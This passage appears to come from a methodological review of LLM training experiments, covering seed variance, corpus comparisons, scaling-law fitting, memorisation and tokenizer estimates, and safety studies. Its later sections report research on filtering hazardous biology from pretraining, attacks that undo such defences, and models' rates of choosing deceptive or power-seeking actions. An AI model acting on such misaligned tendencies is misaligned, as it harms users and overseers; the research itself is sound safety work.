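Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and their training loss also jumped suddenly. Ten runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely (the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56%). If either outlier had been the only run at that size, a chart of accuracy against size would have dipped at 410 million parameters, and readers might well have attributed the dip to the model's shape.

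Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for early signs that a training run would go wrong. They computed statistics on the parameters at each checkpoint and used an algorithm to sort the checkpoints into five phases. The outlier runs departed from the usual sequence of phases well before their accuracy fell. But the researchers could not reliably predict final accuracy until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, when stopping a bad run would save little compute.

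The new runs all have fewer than a billion parameters because larger ones were too expensive, so they can't be used to directly estimate how much the 12-billion-parameter model varies with the seed. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team that trained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times but did not release the checkpoints.

Averaging over seeds isn't always the right goal. In their 2026 position paper, Biderman, Khan and colleagues point out that averaging treats whatever is specific to one seed as noise, a choice researchers often make without saying so. Averaging suits the recipe effect defined earlier, which is an average over random variation. But someone who wants to know why one released model misbehaves needs an explanation of that particular run.

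### Varying the corpus

Pythia covers only two versions of one corpus. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora, including well-known public datasets, mixtures of them, versions with different quality filters, and versions without a particular source such as code or Reddit. For each corpus, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. Every fully trained model received 100 tokens per parameter, and the researchers used formulas to set the batch size and learning rate for each model size.

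Developers often compare training corpora on small models and use the best one to train a large model. Magnusson and colleagues tested how well this works by checking, for each of the 300 possible pairs of corpora, whether the corpus that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model. They judged the large models by their average score over three seeds on ten benchmarks. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each of these small runs used only about 2% as much compute as a large one, because compute grows with the square of model size when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed.

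About 60 pairs were still ranked incorrectly. Some of them were probably near ties, since the scores of 1-billion-parameter models with the same recipe could have a standard deviation as high as 2 percentage points. Other mistakes may be real reversals, where one corpus is better for small models and the other for large ones. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the curves for two corpora cross, but they found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

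The method also worked better on some benchmarks than others. Results from very small models could predict the winner on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but were hardly better than guessing on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On two coding benchmarks, the small models solved almost nothing, so their accuracy was useless for prediction. Using the probability they gave to the correct solution instead predicted the winner about 80% of the time, but this failed on two mathematics benchmarks.

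For claims about the corpus, DataDecide does well on question 1.1, and its seeds help with question 1.4. The seeds are less complete below 1 billion parameters, where Magnusson and colleagues stopped the second and third runs early to save compute. Two public datasets may also differ in sources, age and filtering all at once, so comparing them shows which is better but not why. Removing a single source from a dataset is closer to an ablation.

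A corpus could also produce higher scores because it contains more text that resembles the benchmarks. That resemblance would be a mediator of the corpus's effect. Magnusson and colleagues tested the models in the cloze format, without a list of options, which should reduce any advantage from training on multiple-choice questions but would not remove an advantage from training on more text about the same subjects.

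### Why a fixed ratio hides the effect of size

In DataDecide, the largest model has 250 times as many parameters as the smallest and trains on 250 times as many tokens. This doesn't confound comparisons between corpora, but it makes the effect of parameter count very hard to separate from the effect of the amount of training data.

Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, analyse this problem mathematically. A common scaling law describes the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens as

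*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*.

The first term is the loss from having too few parameters, the second is the loss from having too little data, and *E* is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become. If every run uses *k* tokens per parameter, then *D* = *kN*. If the two exponents are also equal, the law becomes

*L* = (*A* + *B*/*k*^α)/*N*^α + *E*.

The data now determine only the value of the whole bracket. For example, suppose the exponents are 0.5 and every run uses 100 tokens per parameter, so the bracket is *A* + *B*/10, and its value is 500. One researcher might conclude that *A* is 400 and *B* is 1,000, and another that *A* is 300 and *B* is 2,000. Both answers fit every run perfectly. But at 25 tokens per parameter, the bracket is *A* + *B*/5, so the first researcher would predict 600 and the second 700. This is the same problem of missing overlap as in the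 earlier example, where size and safety training always occurred together.

The exponents in the Chinchilla study were 0.34 and 0.28. Because they differ, the two effects can be separated in principle, but the exponents are so close that small errors in the measured losses produce large errors in *A* and *B*.

Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models to test whether varying the ratio helps. In 97.3% of comparisons, fits to runs with freely varying ratios predicted the loss of held-out models better than fits to runs at 12 fixed ratios. They also list DataDecide as an example of a design with a single ratio. In DataDecide, eight methods of fitting scaling laws did no better than ranking the corpora at one small size.

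The final Pythia models all have the same *D*, so the second term is constant and can't be separated from *E*. Comparing these models can show what extra parameters add at 300 billion tokens, but not what extra tokens would add. The intermediate checkpoints do vary in the number of tokens, but the difficulty with the learning rate applies to them.

### How far the suites are from frontier models

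| Suite | Year | Parameters | Main factors varied | Tokens per parameter in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | Size, duplicates in the corpus | 25 to 4,300 |
| PolyPythias | 2025 | 14 million to 410 million | Size, seed | 730 to 21,000 |
| DataDecide | 2025 | 4 million to 1 billion | Corpus, size, seed | 100 |
| Models by Kricheli and colleagues | 2026 | 5 million to 77 million | Size, number of tokens, corpus | Many values |

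The later suites in this table stop at smaller model sizes than Pythia because their developers used their compute to train more variations. The largest model from 2026 is only slightly larger than Pythia's smallest. Magnusson and colleagues estimate that the largest Pythia run used about 2 × 10²² operations and their own largest run about 7 × 10²⁰.

Outsiders can't calculate the exact gap to the frontier because the sizes of most closed models are secret, but they can get a rough idea by comparing hardware use. All of DataDecide took about 820,000 H100 hours. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, which is the scale of a frontier run, could have trained all of it in about 41 hours at the same efficiency.

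The gap in post-training is harder to quantify. All the models in the table are only pretrained, whereas the assistants people use have also had extensive post-training. Leaving out post-training removes a confounder, but the suites then provide little direct evidence about behaviour that comes mainly from it, such as refusing harmful requests. Researchers could give every Pythia model the same post-training and then test for refusal, but they would still need evidence that the result holds for a much larger model with more elaborate post-training.

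Open training records can help with the larger models that nobody will train twice. König and colleagues mention the Marin Project, an open-science initiative that documents its training recipes and metadata. Such records would let an assessor replace many "no information" answers with facts, although documenting two runs does not make them comparable.

### Measuring memorisation within one run

Comparisons within one training run avoid differences in recipe, but the items compared may still not be comparable. Biderman and colleagues found that, in Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on certain tasks began to rise with the frequency of the relevant terms in the training data after about 65,000 steps. One task was multiplication, where frequent numbers may simply be easier, as multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 37.

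In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) measured memorisation as how much training on a passage raises the probability that the model gives to that passage. They could not observe what probability the same model would have given the passage without that training, so they estimated the effect using difference-in-differences, a method from economics.

They used Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile and proceeded as follows:

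1. They grouped the training text by the 1,000-step interval in which the model saw it, to match the available checkpoints.
2. They sampled 100 passages from each interval, about 14,300 in all, and another 2,000 that the models never trained on.
3. They measured the log-probability of every sampled passage at successive checkpoints. A value closer to zero means that the model finds the passage more predictable.
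4. For each group, they calculated the change since the last checkpoint before training on it, and subtracted the change in the held-out passages over the same period.

With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in this interval | −310 | −285 | +25 |
| Held-out passages | −300 | −290 | +10 |

The estimated effect is 25 − 10 = 15. Comparing the two groups only at the end would give an estimate of 5, because the training passages were less predictable to begin with.

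The method assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the training (parallel trends). Shuffling the text at random makes this plausible. The method also assumes that training on a passage has no effect before it happens. This could fail if a close copy of the passage appeared earlier, so using the deduplicated corpus is a sensible precaution.

Lesci and colleagues found that larger models memorised more strongly and for longer, while the 70-million-parameter model retained no measurable trace of earlier passages. Much of what the models memorised had faded by the end of the first pass through the data, and the most recent passages left the strongest traces. Memorisation followed a similar pattern in the 12-billion and 410-million models, so smaller models helped to predict the pattern in the larger one.

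Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate makes a model overwrite what it learned earlier. The smallest Pythia model has about eight times the learning rate of the largest, so its learning rate, as well as its size, might make it forget more. Running the same analysis on small models with a lower learning rate would help separate the two effects.

The finding about recent passages also conflicts with the original Pythia study, in which a passage's position in the training order made no difference to memorisation. Biderman and colleagues gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised only if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. Lesci and colleagues think that the different measures and statistical methods explain the disagreement. Recent training could well make passages slightly more predictable on average without making many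 more of them reproducible word for word. Lesci and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early in training so that the model forgets it. Biderman and colleagues also recommend placing it early, but only because developers would then notice any memorisation sooner.

### Measuring the effect of a tokenizer

A tokenizer may represent a string such as "hello" as one token or as two, such as "he" and "llo". *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates how this choice affects the probability a model assigns to the string. Directly comparing strings that have their own token with strings that don't would be confounded, because tokenizers give single tokens mainly to common strings, which are also easier to predict.

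The solution is the comparison mentioned earlier, between strings just inside and just outside the vocabulary's cutoff, called a regression discontinuity design. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly joining two existing tokens, often the pair that occurs together most frequently, until they reach a set size such as 32,000. Lesci and colleagues continued the procedure past that point to find out which strings would have come next. The cutoff is a fair dividing line because the vocabulary size is chosen without regard to any particular string.

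They trained new models because the published information on Pythia did not include the strings beyond its cutoff. For each string, they averaged the log-probability of its letters over the contexts in which it appeared. They then fitted a line through these averages by rank, using a window of 5,000 strings around the cutoff, and allowed the line to jump at the cutoff. The size of the jump is the estimated effect of representing a string as a single token.

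In a model with 57 million parameters, not counting those in the token tables, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings with their own token and −10.60 for strings without one. This difference of 2.88 means that having its own token made a string about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the factor was about 2.7. Estimates from fewer than 500 strings were unstable, but they became stable once the window included at least 1,000 strings on each side. More flexible curves gave similar results.

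Strictly speaking, the estimate applies only to strings near the cutoff, not to very common words. It is still a reason for caution when comparing models from different families by the probability they give to a text, because part of any difference may come from how their tokenizers divide the text.

### All the items share the same parameters

Sharing parameters makes interference between items a concern for both designs, and König and colleagues note that researchers have paid the problem little attention.

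Subtracting the improvement on held-out text is likely to underestimate memorisation. Training on a news report about a trial may make a held-out report on the same trial more predictable, and the subtraction then removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure.

For tokenizers, the bias could go the other way. The probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to one, so if a string gains probability from having its own token, others must lose some. If part of the loss falls on strings just beyond the cutoff, the jump will be larger than the gain from having a single token.

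More items would make either estimate more precise but would not remove this bias. Further training runs could help show how large the bias is. Lesci and colleagues already trained models with vocabularies of 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, so thousands of strings have their own token in one model but not in another. Comparing the same strings across those models would provide a check, but it would not isolate the effect of any single token because so many change at once.

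## What can ablations and matched retraining establish?

In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a training recipe, retrain the model or continue its training, and measure how the result differs. The Pythia rerun with swapped pronouns is an example. Because the researchers decide which run gets the change, both runs have the same developer, release date and tokenizer. But the measured effect is specific to the recipe, and changing one part at a time doesn't show how the effect would differ in another recipe.

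### When two changes depend on each other

Suppose a developer has new pretraining data and a new post-training method. The scores below are invented.

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 50 | 53 |
| New data | 52 | 62 |

One-factor ablations change one part of the old recipe at a time, so they can miss an interaction, which is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not account for. For example, a team might find that the new data adds 2 points and the new post-training adds 3, and so expect 5 points from adopting both, when the true gain is 12. The extra 7 points are the interaction. They might arise because the new data contains worked solutions that a model uses only after the new post-training.

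Let *D* be 1 for the new data and 0 for the old, and let *P* do the same for post-training. The four scores then follow

score = 50 + 2*D* + 3*P* + 7*DP*.

The last term is zero unless both changes are present. The one-factor team never trains a model with both changes, so it could not estimate the 7 however many extra seeds it ran for its three models. A factorial design trains every combination and can estimate all four numbers.

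Researchers often do the reverse and remove parts from a finished system. Removing the new data from the new recipe lowers the score by 62 − 53 = 9 points, and removing the new post-training lowers it by 62 − 52 = 10. These losses total 19 points, although the whole improvement was 12. The 9 and 10 are both correct, but a paper that reports them as shares of the improvement counts the interaction twice.

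Introducing the changes in sequence doesn't settle how to divide the 12-point gain either, because the split depends on the order. If the data change comes first, it adds 2 points and the post-training change adds 10. If the post-training change comes first, it adds 3 points and the data change adds 9. Averaging over the two orders gives 5.5 for the data and 6.5 for the post-training, which add up to 12, but neither average is the effect of any change the developer could make.

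Interactions are also harder to measure than simple effects. If runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points. The interaction combines four runs (62 − 53 − 52 + 50), so its standard error is 4 points, and an estimate of 7 could be mostly noise. Using four seeds for each combination would reduce the standard error to 2 points but require 16 training runs. Each additional yes-or-no ingredient doubles the number of combinations, so researchers have to guess which ingredients are likely to interact.

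### Equal tuning

An ablation can keep every setting identical and still be unfair. If an old method and a new one work best at different learning rates, testing both at the same rate favours whichever method that rate suits better. For a fair comparison, both methods need the same opportunity to be tuned.

Unequal tuning can make one method look better than another when the two are equally good. Suppose both methods have the same average score, and scores vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 2 points. A team tries 20 settings for its own method and reports the best score, but runs the older method once. The best of 20 scores is about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the team's method will appear to lead by nearly 4 points on average. Rerunning the winning setting with new seeds would remove this advantage, but not the advantage of a setting that really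 is better.

Tuning and accounting choices also led two influential scaling studies to disagree about how a developer should divide a compute budget *C* between parameters and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best number of parameters grows as *C*^0.73, while the Chinchilla study found *C*^0.50 in 2022. Under the first result, a developer with 100 times more compute should train a model about 29 times larger on 3.5 times as many tokens. Under the second, the developer should use 10 times as many of each.

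Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the Kaplan result on two datasets and then traced the gap to three causes:

- **Last-layer cost.** The final layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Its share of the computation is largest in small models, so how researchers count it changes the apparent trend.
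- **Warm-up.** Training usually begins with a period in which the learning rate rises gradually. A warm-up of 3,000 steps takes up 30% of a 10,000-step run but only 3% of a 100,000-step run, so a fixed length handicaps the short runs.
- **Optimiser tuning.** The optimiser is the algorithm that updates the parameters, and its best settings change with scale. With small batches, one setting of the common AdamW optimiser turned out to be essential.

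With these three corrected, the result agreed closely with Chinchilla. The Chinchilla paper had also implied an explanation, that the learning rate must decline on a carefully chosen schedule. Porian and colleagues tested this and found that such a schedule was not essential.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the disagreement between the two studies to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Their count left out the embedding tables, which hold the numbers that represent each token. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and separate tables for input and output. In a 70-million-parameter model with a width of 512, the two tables take up about 51 million parameters, leaving 19 million. In a 12-billion-parameter model with a width of 5,120, they take up about 4% of the total. From the smaller model to the larger,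 the total grows about 170-fold, but the count without the tables grows about 600-fold. Leaving out the tables therefore exaggerates how fast size grows among small models. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study at a small scale using Kaplan's count, they got coefficients close to Kaplan's.

The two explanations overlap, since the output table is the model's last layer, but they differ in how much they attribute to the remaining causes. There may be no single correct division, because if the causes interact, each one's share depends on the order in which researchers correct them, as with the data and post-training above. In terms of the adapted ROBINS-I questions, warm-up and tuning are confounders because the same choice suited some model sizes better than others, while the parameter count is an error in classifying the intervention. Both teams ultimately endorse Chinchilla's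 exponent.

### Removing a topic from the training data

Few research groups can afford several matched pretraining runs of models large enough to raise interesting safety questions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) carried out such runs in *Deep Ignorance*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as the Pythia model of that size. They tested whether leaving text on a hazardous area of biology out of the training data would keep a model from acquiring the knowledge, and whether the ignorance would last.

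Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage developers call midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of more selected material. The baseline used unfiltered text. For the other four arms, O'Brien and colleagues applied one of two filters at each stage, covering every combination. The stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. The milder one ran those documents through a classifier and kept the ones classified as harmless.

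| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Hazard test, multiple choice | Hazard test, cloze | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Mild | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Mild | Mild | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Mild | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

The hazard tests measure knowledge that is related to the dangerous topic but harmless in itself, and guessing would score 25%. All four filtered models scored well below the baseline, and at about chance in the cloze format.

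The differences among the filtered models, however, aren't reliable enough to rank the filters. With 868 multiple-choice questions, the limited sample alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 points. Using the strict filter instead of the mild one in midtraining appears to raise hazardous knowledge by about 1.4 points on one test and lower it on the other.

One of the general benchmarks also works as an accidental negative control. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which should have little to do with biology, but scores ranged from 47% for the baseline to 54% for one of the filtered models. Something other than the removed knowledge, perhaps the random seed or the replacement text, can evidently move a score by 7 points. The drop in multiple-choice scores is of similar size, so it would be weak evidence if it came from one filtered run. But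 all four filtered runs show the drop and score near chance on the cloze test, which is much harder to explain by such effects. The single baseline run remains a weak point because every comparison depends on it.

Removing documents always changes something else. The strict filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues kept the total at 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on some text more than once, and they chose replacement documents to preserve the proportion of scientific writing. They could have trained the filtered models for less time instead, but then the amount of training would have differed. They therefore estimated the combined effect of filtering documents and replacing them, and a developer with a fixed training budget would also do both.

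The team checked what the test measured more carefully than most. On the original hazard benchmark, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models could all answer 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone, so the team dropped those questions. To test whether the filters had removed practice with multiple-choice questions along with the biology, they followed the method of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues and fine-tuned the baseline and a filtered model on about 99,000 practice documents. The gap between the two models was 9.7 points before this training and 9.8 after, so unfamiliarity with the format is unlikely to explain it.

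The more striking result is that filtering withstood further training better than post-training defences did. O'Brien and colleagues gave the baseline one such defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text. It did about as well as filtering on direct tests but quickly wore off when the team trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, whereas the filtered models' hazard scores did not change. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on text about the removed topic, over ten times more than the post-training defences. However, a filtered model could still use information about that topic when it was in the prompt, and none of the defences held when the team combined further training with information in the prompt.

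The error bars in these experiments come from repeating the attacks on the same pretrained models, so they leave out variation between pretraining runs. The pretraining alone was done under a $476,000 computing contract, which explains why it wasn't repeated. The models had no instruction tuning, and the outcome measured was factual knowledge of one subject.

### Adding text about how AI systems behave

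*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) built on this work to test a different hypothesis. Training data includes a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model might learn from this writing how "an AI" behaves, and then behave the same way when asked to play an AI assistant.

The baseline was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, with a new midtraining stage. The other models were the same size but had different training data. One was trained on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two others were trained on the original text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI chooses the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's. The documents imitated research papers, news reports, fiction and other forms. A fifth model combined the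 filter with the aligned documents.

The main outcome is how often a model chooses the misaligned action from two options in 4,174 short scenarios written by Claude Opus 4.5. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these scenarios. Tice and colleagues left the other 1,503 out of the documents to test whether any effect would generalise.

| Pretraining and midtraining data | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-out scenarios |
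|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Misaligned documents added | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Aligned documents added | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Filtered, aligned documents added | 4.2% | 4.0% |

The cleanest comparison in this table is between the two arms with added documents and unfiltered text. Both received the same amount of synthetic text about the same scenarios, around 2,800 documents per scenario, but differed in what the AI in the documents chose to do. Neither the extra tokens nor the documents' artificial style can explain the resulting 42-point gap, because both arms had them. Comparisons with the unfiltered baseline are less clean because it had no synthetic text and was trained on its data in a different order.

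Each arm is one run, which took about 20,000 H100 hours, and the reported standard errors cover only eight variations of the prompt. Tice and colleagues cite the PolyPythias study as evidence that training is fairly stable across seeds, but that study covered only much smaller models and found outliers even among them. In their position paper, Biderman and colleagues also cite evidence that runs with different seeds fall into separate clusters of behaviour near the point where an ability emerges. A 42-point gap would remain even with a good deal of such variation, but the 6-point increase from the misaligned documents might not, and it disappears on the held-out scenarios.

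Part of the 14-point difference between the unfiltered and filtered models could come from bias towards one answer position, which was strongest in the unfiltered model. Every question appears in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. Suppose a model answers by position half the time and otherwise chooses the misaligned action 40% of the time. It scores 45%, and removing the position bias would lower its score to 40% without changing its preferences.

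Filtering and aligned documents were tested in a two-by-two design, and whether they reinforce each other depends on the scale used. Filtering alone lowers the rate by 13.8 points, and aligned documents alone lower it by 35.5. Adding these reductions would give an impossible rate of −4.6%, so in points the combination achieves less than the sum of the separate effects. In proportions, it achieves slightly more than expected. Filtering alone leaves 69% of the original rate, and the same proportional reduction would take the 9.2% rate with aligned documents down to 6.4%, but the observed rate is 4.2%. Researchers who claim that two safety measures reinforce each other should state which scale they are using, particularly when one measure has already brought the rate close to zero.

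It is also uncertain what the models learned from the documents. The training documents were written around the test scenarios, which is a form of training on the test task. The fall from 40% to 6% on held-out scenarios means that the effect extends beyond the situations in the documents, though the questions still have the same form and similar themes. When Tice and colleagues instead used fiction about friendly and dependable AI characters, the results were much worse. They suggest this may be mainly because the main documents closely matched the test. Scores on their broader personality tests changed little. They also acknowledge that choosing between two written options is very different from acting with tools and a real opportunity.

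After post-training, the model trained with aligned documents scored somewhat lower on general ability, averaging 45% on seven benchmarks compared with 49% for the unfiltered model. It scored 11 points lower on each of two reasoning tests. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the documents and how much to chance or the changed order of the data.

### Comparing a model before and after post-training

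Developers of open models often publish a checkpoint after each stage of training. Researchers can then compare a model with its earlier version, which keeps the architecture and pretraining constant. Tice and colleagues gave all their pretrained models the same post-training, closely following two stages used for Olmo 3, an openly documented model. They first instruction-tuned the models on 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 about safety, and then did preference training on 270,000 pairs of answers.

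The rates below are for the covered scenarios. After post-training, the models received the instruction "You are an AI assistant."

| Synthetic documents added to unfiltered text | Before post-training | After post-training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% | −3.7 |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | +3.2 |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | −24.0 |
| Misaligned, in midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | −20.4 |
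| Misaligned, in a short final stage | 73.5% | 47.5% | −26.0 |

The same post-training lowered the rate by 24 points in one model and raised it by 3 points in another, so no single figure describes its effect here.

The third row shows an interaction in which post-training reverses the effect of misaligned documents. Before post-training, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout was 6 points worse than the model trained on none. Afterwards it was 14 points better. A team would therefore advise against such documents if it tested only base models, but might recommend them if it tested only finished ones.

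Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a lot of early exposure to bad behaviour represents it more clearly, so post-training can target it more easily. Other researchers have proposed this for toxic text. But the models that saw misaligned documents only late in training remained worse than the baseline after post-training, so exposure alone is not enough and the timing must matter too. The model that saw the documents throughout had also shown an unexpected drop in its misalignment rate at the start of midtraining. The drop was sharp even though the proportion of misaligned documents stayed the same, and the team found no obvious error that would explain it. A peculiarity of that one run could account for both the drop and the model's post-training result. Repeating the run with another seed would test this better than any further analysis of the existing model.

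Before-and-after comparisons also have weaknesses. The prompts in the two columns are not identical, so part of each change may come from how the models were tested. The post-training also taught the models to follow instructions, gave them more multiple-choice practice and added about 4 billion tokens of training. The safety examples were only a small part of it, and most of them concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, whereas the scenarios were about deception and power-seeking. To isolate the effect of the safety examples, researchers would need another arm with the same post-training minus those examples. Testing after each stage would also show whether the change came from instruction tuning or preference training.

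Comparisons between models at the same stage avoid most of these problems if the models share the rest of their recipe. Tice and colleagues also tested a released Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters, which chose the misaligned action 13.6% of the time under the same instruction. Their own unfiltered model, with similar post-training, did so 41.0% of the time. This 27-point difference can't be credited to Olmo 3's pretraining data, because the two models came from different developers and their pretraining differed from start to finish. The comparison is as confounded as any other between published models. The 14-point reversal may be puzzling, but it came from matched models and is not confounded in this way.

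### Sound results that do not carry over

In the notation of König and colleagues, internal and external validity become two separate equalities. Let β be the difference that a study estimates, ψ′ the recipe it used and ψ the recipe that somebody wants to improve. Applying the study's result requires both:

β = τ(*a*, *y*; ψ′) and τ(*a*, *y*; ψ′) = τ(*a*, *y*; ψ).

Confounding can make a study's result wrong for the setup it tested, but even an unconfounded result may not apply to other setups. In the invented example at the start, new data added 2 points under the old post-training. That result was unconfounded, but a developer using the new post-training would gain 9 points from the same data.

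A better-matched comparison at the original scale can fix a confounded result but not one that fails to transfer, because no experiment with the recipe ψ′ can show the effect in ψ.

Findings fail to transfer often enough that a single ablation should not settle a general question. König and colleagues cite several studies in which scaling laws for model and dataset size held only while the mixture of pretraining data stayed the same. Earlier work by Anthropic had changed a model's beliefs by training it on false documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried a large-scale version, adding false documents to the filtered data. They found no convincing benefit, and the documents often *raised* scores on the hazard tests. They suspect that text that sounded like the subject helped the models guess, which would make the result partly a measurement problem.

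Filtering that works for one kind of outcome may not work for another. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their success with studies that filtered out toxic or generally harmful text, where the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than unfiltered ones. They propose that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. A model can acquire these tendencies from almost anywhere in the data, and may need to understand them to avoid them.

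The results of *Alignment Pretraining* fit this proposal only in part. Choosing misaligned actions is a tendency, and filtering out discussion of AI reduced it. After post-training, the filtered model chose misaligned actions 31% of the time, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model. But showing the model examples of an AI considering a bad option and rejecting it worked far better than filtering. The filtered model also scored worse than the unfiltered one on a test of manipulative and callous traits, perhaps because it had learned little about how an AI should behave and so answered closer to chance. The distinction between knowledge and tendencies is a reasonable hypothesis, but nobody has yet tested it by applying the same filter design to both within one set of matched models.

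Scale is the hardest gap to close. König and colleagues list *Deep Ignorance* among studies that keep the number of parameters but train on fewer tokens than a developer would normally use. More training could weaken the protection that filtering provides. In tests, the keyword list caught about 98% of the relevant documents. At that rate, 2,000 get through if a corpus contains 100,000 of them, and 20,000 get through if the corpus is ten times as large with the same proportion. A larger model may also remember more from each document. For *Alignment Pretraining*, scale might instead strengthen the effect, since Tice and colleagues cite evidence that habits from pretraining become harder to change as models and datasets grow. Both arguments still need to be tested with larger runs.

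Checking whether the result transfers to other post-training recipes takes much less compute. The instruction tuning used about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. With little more compute than the original study used, researchers could put every pretrained model through several kinds of post-training, including the extended reinforcement learning that frontier developers now use, and find out whether the 14-point reversal depends on the original recipe.

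## What can be learned from models that already exist?

An observational scaling analysis, unlike an ablation, needs no new training runs. Researchers collect the benchmark scores of published models, along with whatever the developers have disclosed about size and training, and look for statistical relationships. This is the cheapest way to study large models, but researchers cannot control how the models differ.

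*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the best-known method. An ordinary scaling law describes a single model family, which usually has only three to five sizes. Pooling families gives many more data points, but the same amount of compute produces a much better model in one family than in another. Ruan and colleagues therefore relate compute to a measure of capability, and that measure to the outcome they want to predict.

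### From a table of scores to a prediction

The method has four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ruan and colleagues used 77 base models from 21 families. Their eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English.
2. Reduce the columns to a few capability measures by principal component analysis. A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores. The weights of the first component capture as much of the variation between models as possible, those of the second capture as much as possible of what remains, and so on.
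3. For each family, fit a straight line that relates capability to the logarithm of training compute.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, from the capability measures to a new outcome, such as accuracy on another task. All families share this curve.

Steps 3 and 4 correspond to two equations:

*S* = *θ*_f log *C* + *ν*_f

*Y* = σ(*βS* + *α*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

*S* is capability, *C* is compute and *Y* is accuracy on the new task. The subscript f means that *θ* and *ν* differ between families, while *β* and *α* are the same for all.

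In an invented example with one capability measure, *S*, and training compute *C*, family A follows *S* = 2 log₁₀ *C* − 43 and family B follows *S* = 2 log₁₀ *C* − 42. With 10²² operations, A's model reaches a capability of 1 and B's reaches 2. If the shared curve is σ(1.5*S* − 3), A's model will solve 18% of the new task and B's 50%. Family A would need about 3.2 × 10²² operations to match the capability of B's model. Ruan and colleagues use this kind of conversion to express every model's capability as the compute a Llama 2 model would have needed.

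In the real data, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores and the first three for about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within model families, the first component rose almost linearly with log compute (*R*² above 0.9). However, the families average fewer than four models each, and a straight line often fits three or four rising points well, so the high *R*² is weaker evidence of a linear relationship than it seems.

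### What the method predicted

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models, none trained with more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and predicted the scores of the other 30. They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and later checked them against 20 models released by that September.

One test used four tasks on which earlier research had reported sudden jumps in ability, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. The capability measures predicted the stronger models' scores much more accurately than compute did. For the arithmetic tasks, the researchers cut the compute limit by three quarters and removed the maths benchmark from the capability measures, because the prediction would otherwise have been too easy.

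Another test concerned agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. The predictions were accurate for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and for GPT-4 on another. With only three predictions about two models, this test is weaker evidence than the tests with 30 held-out models.

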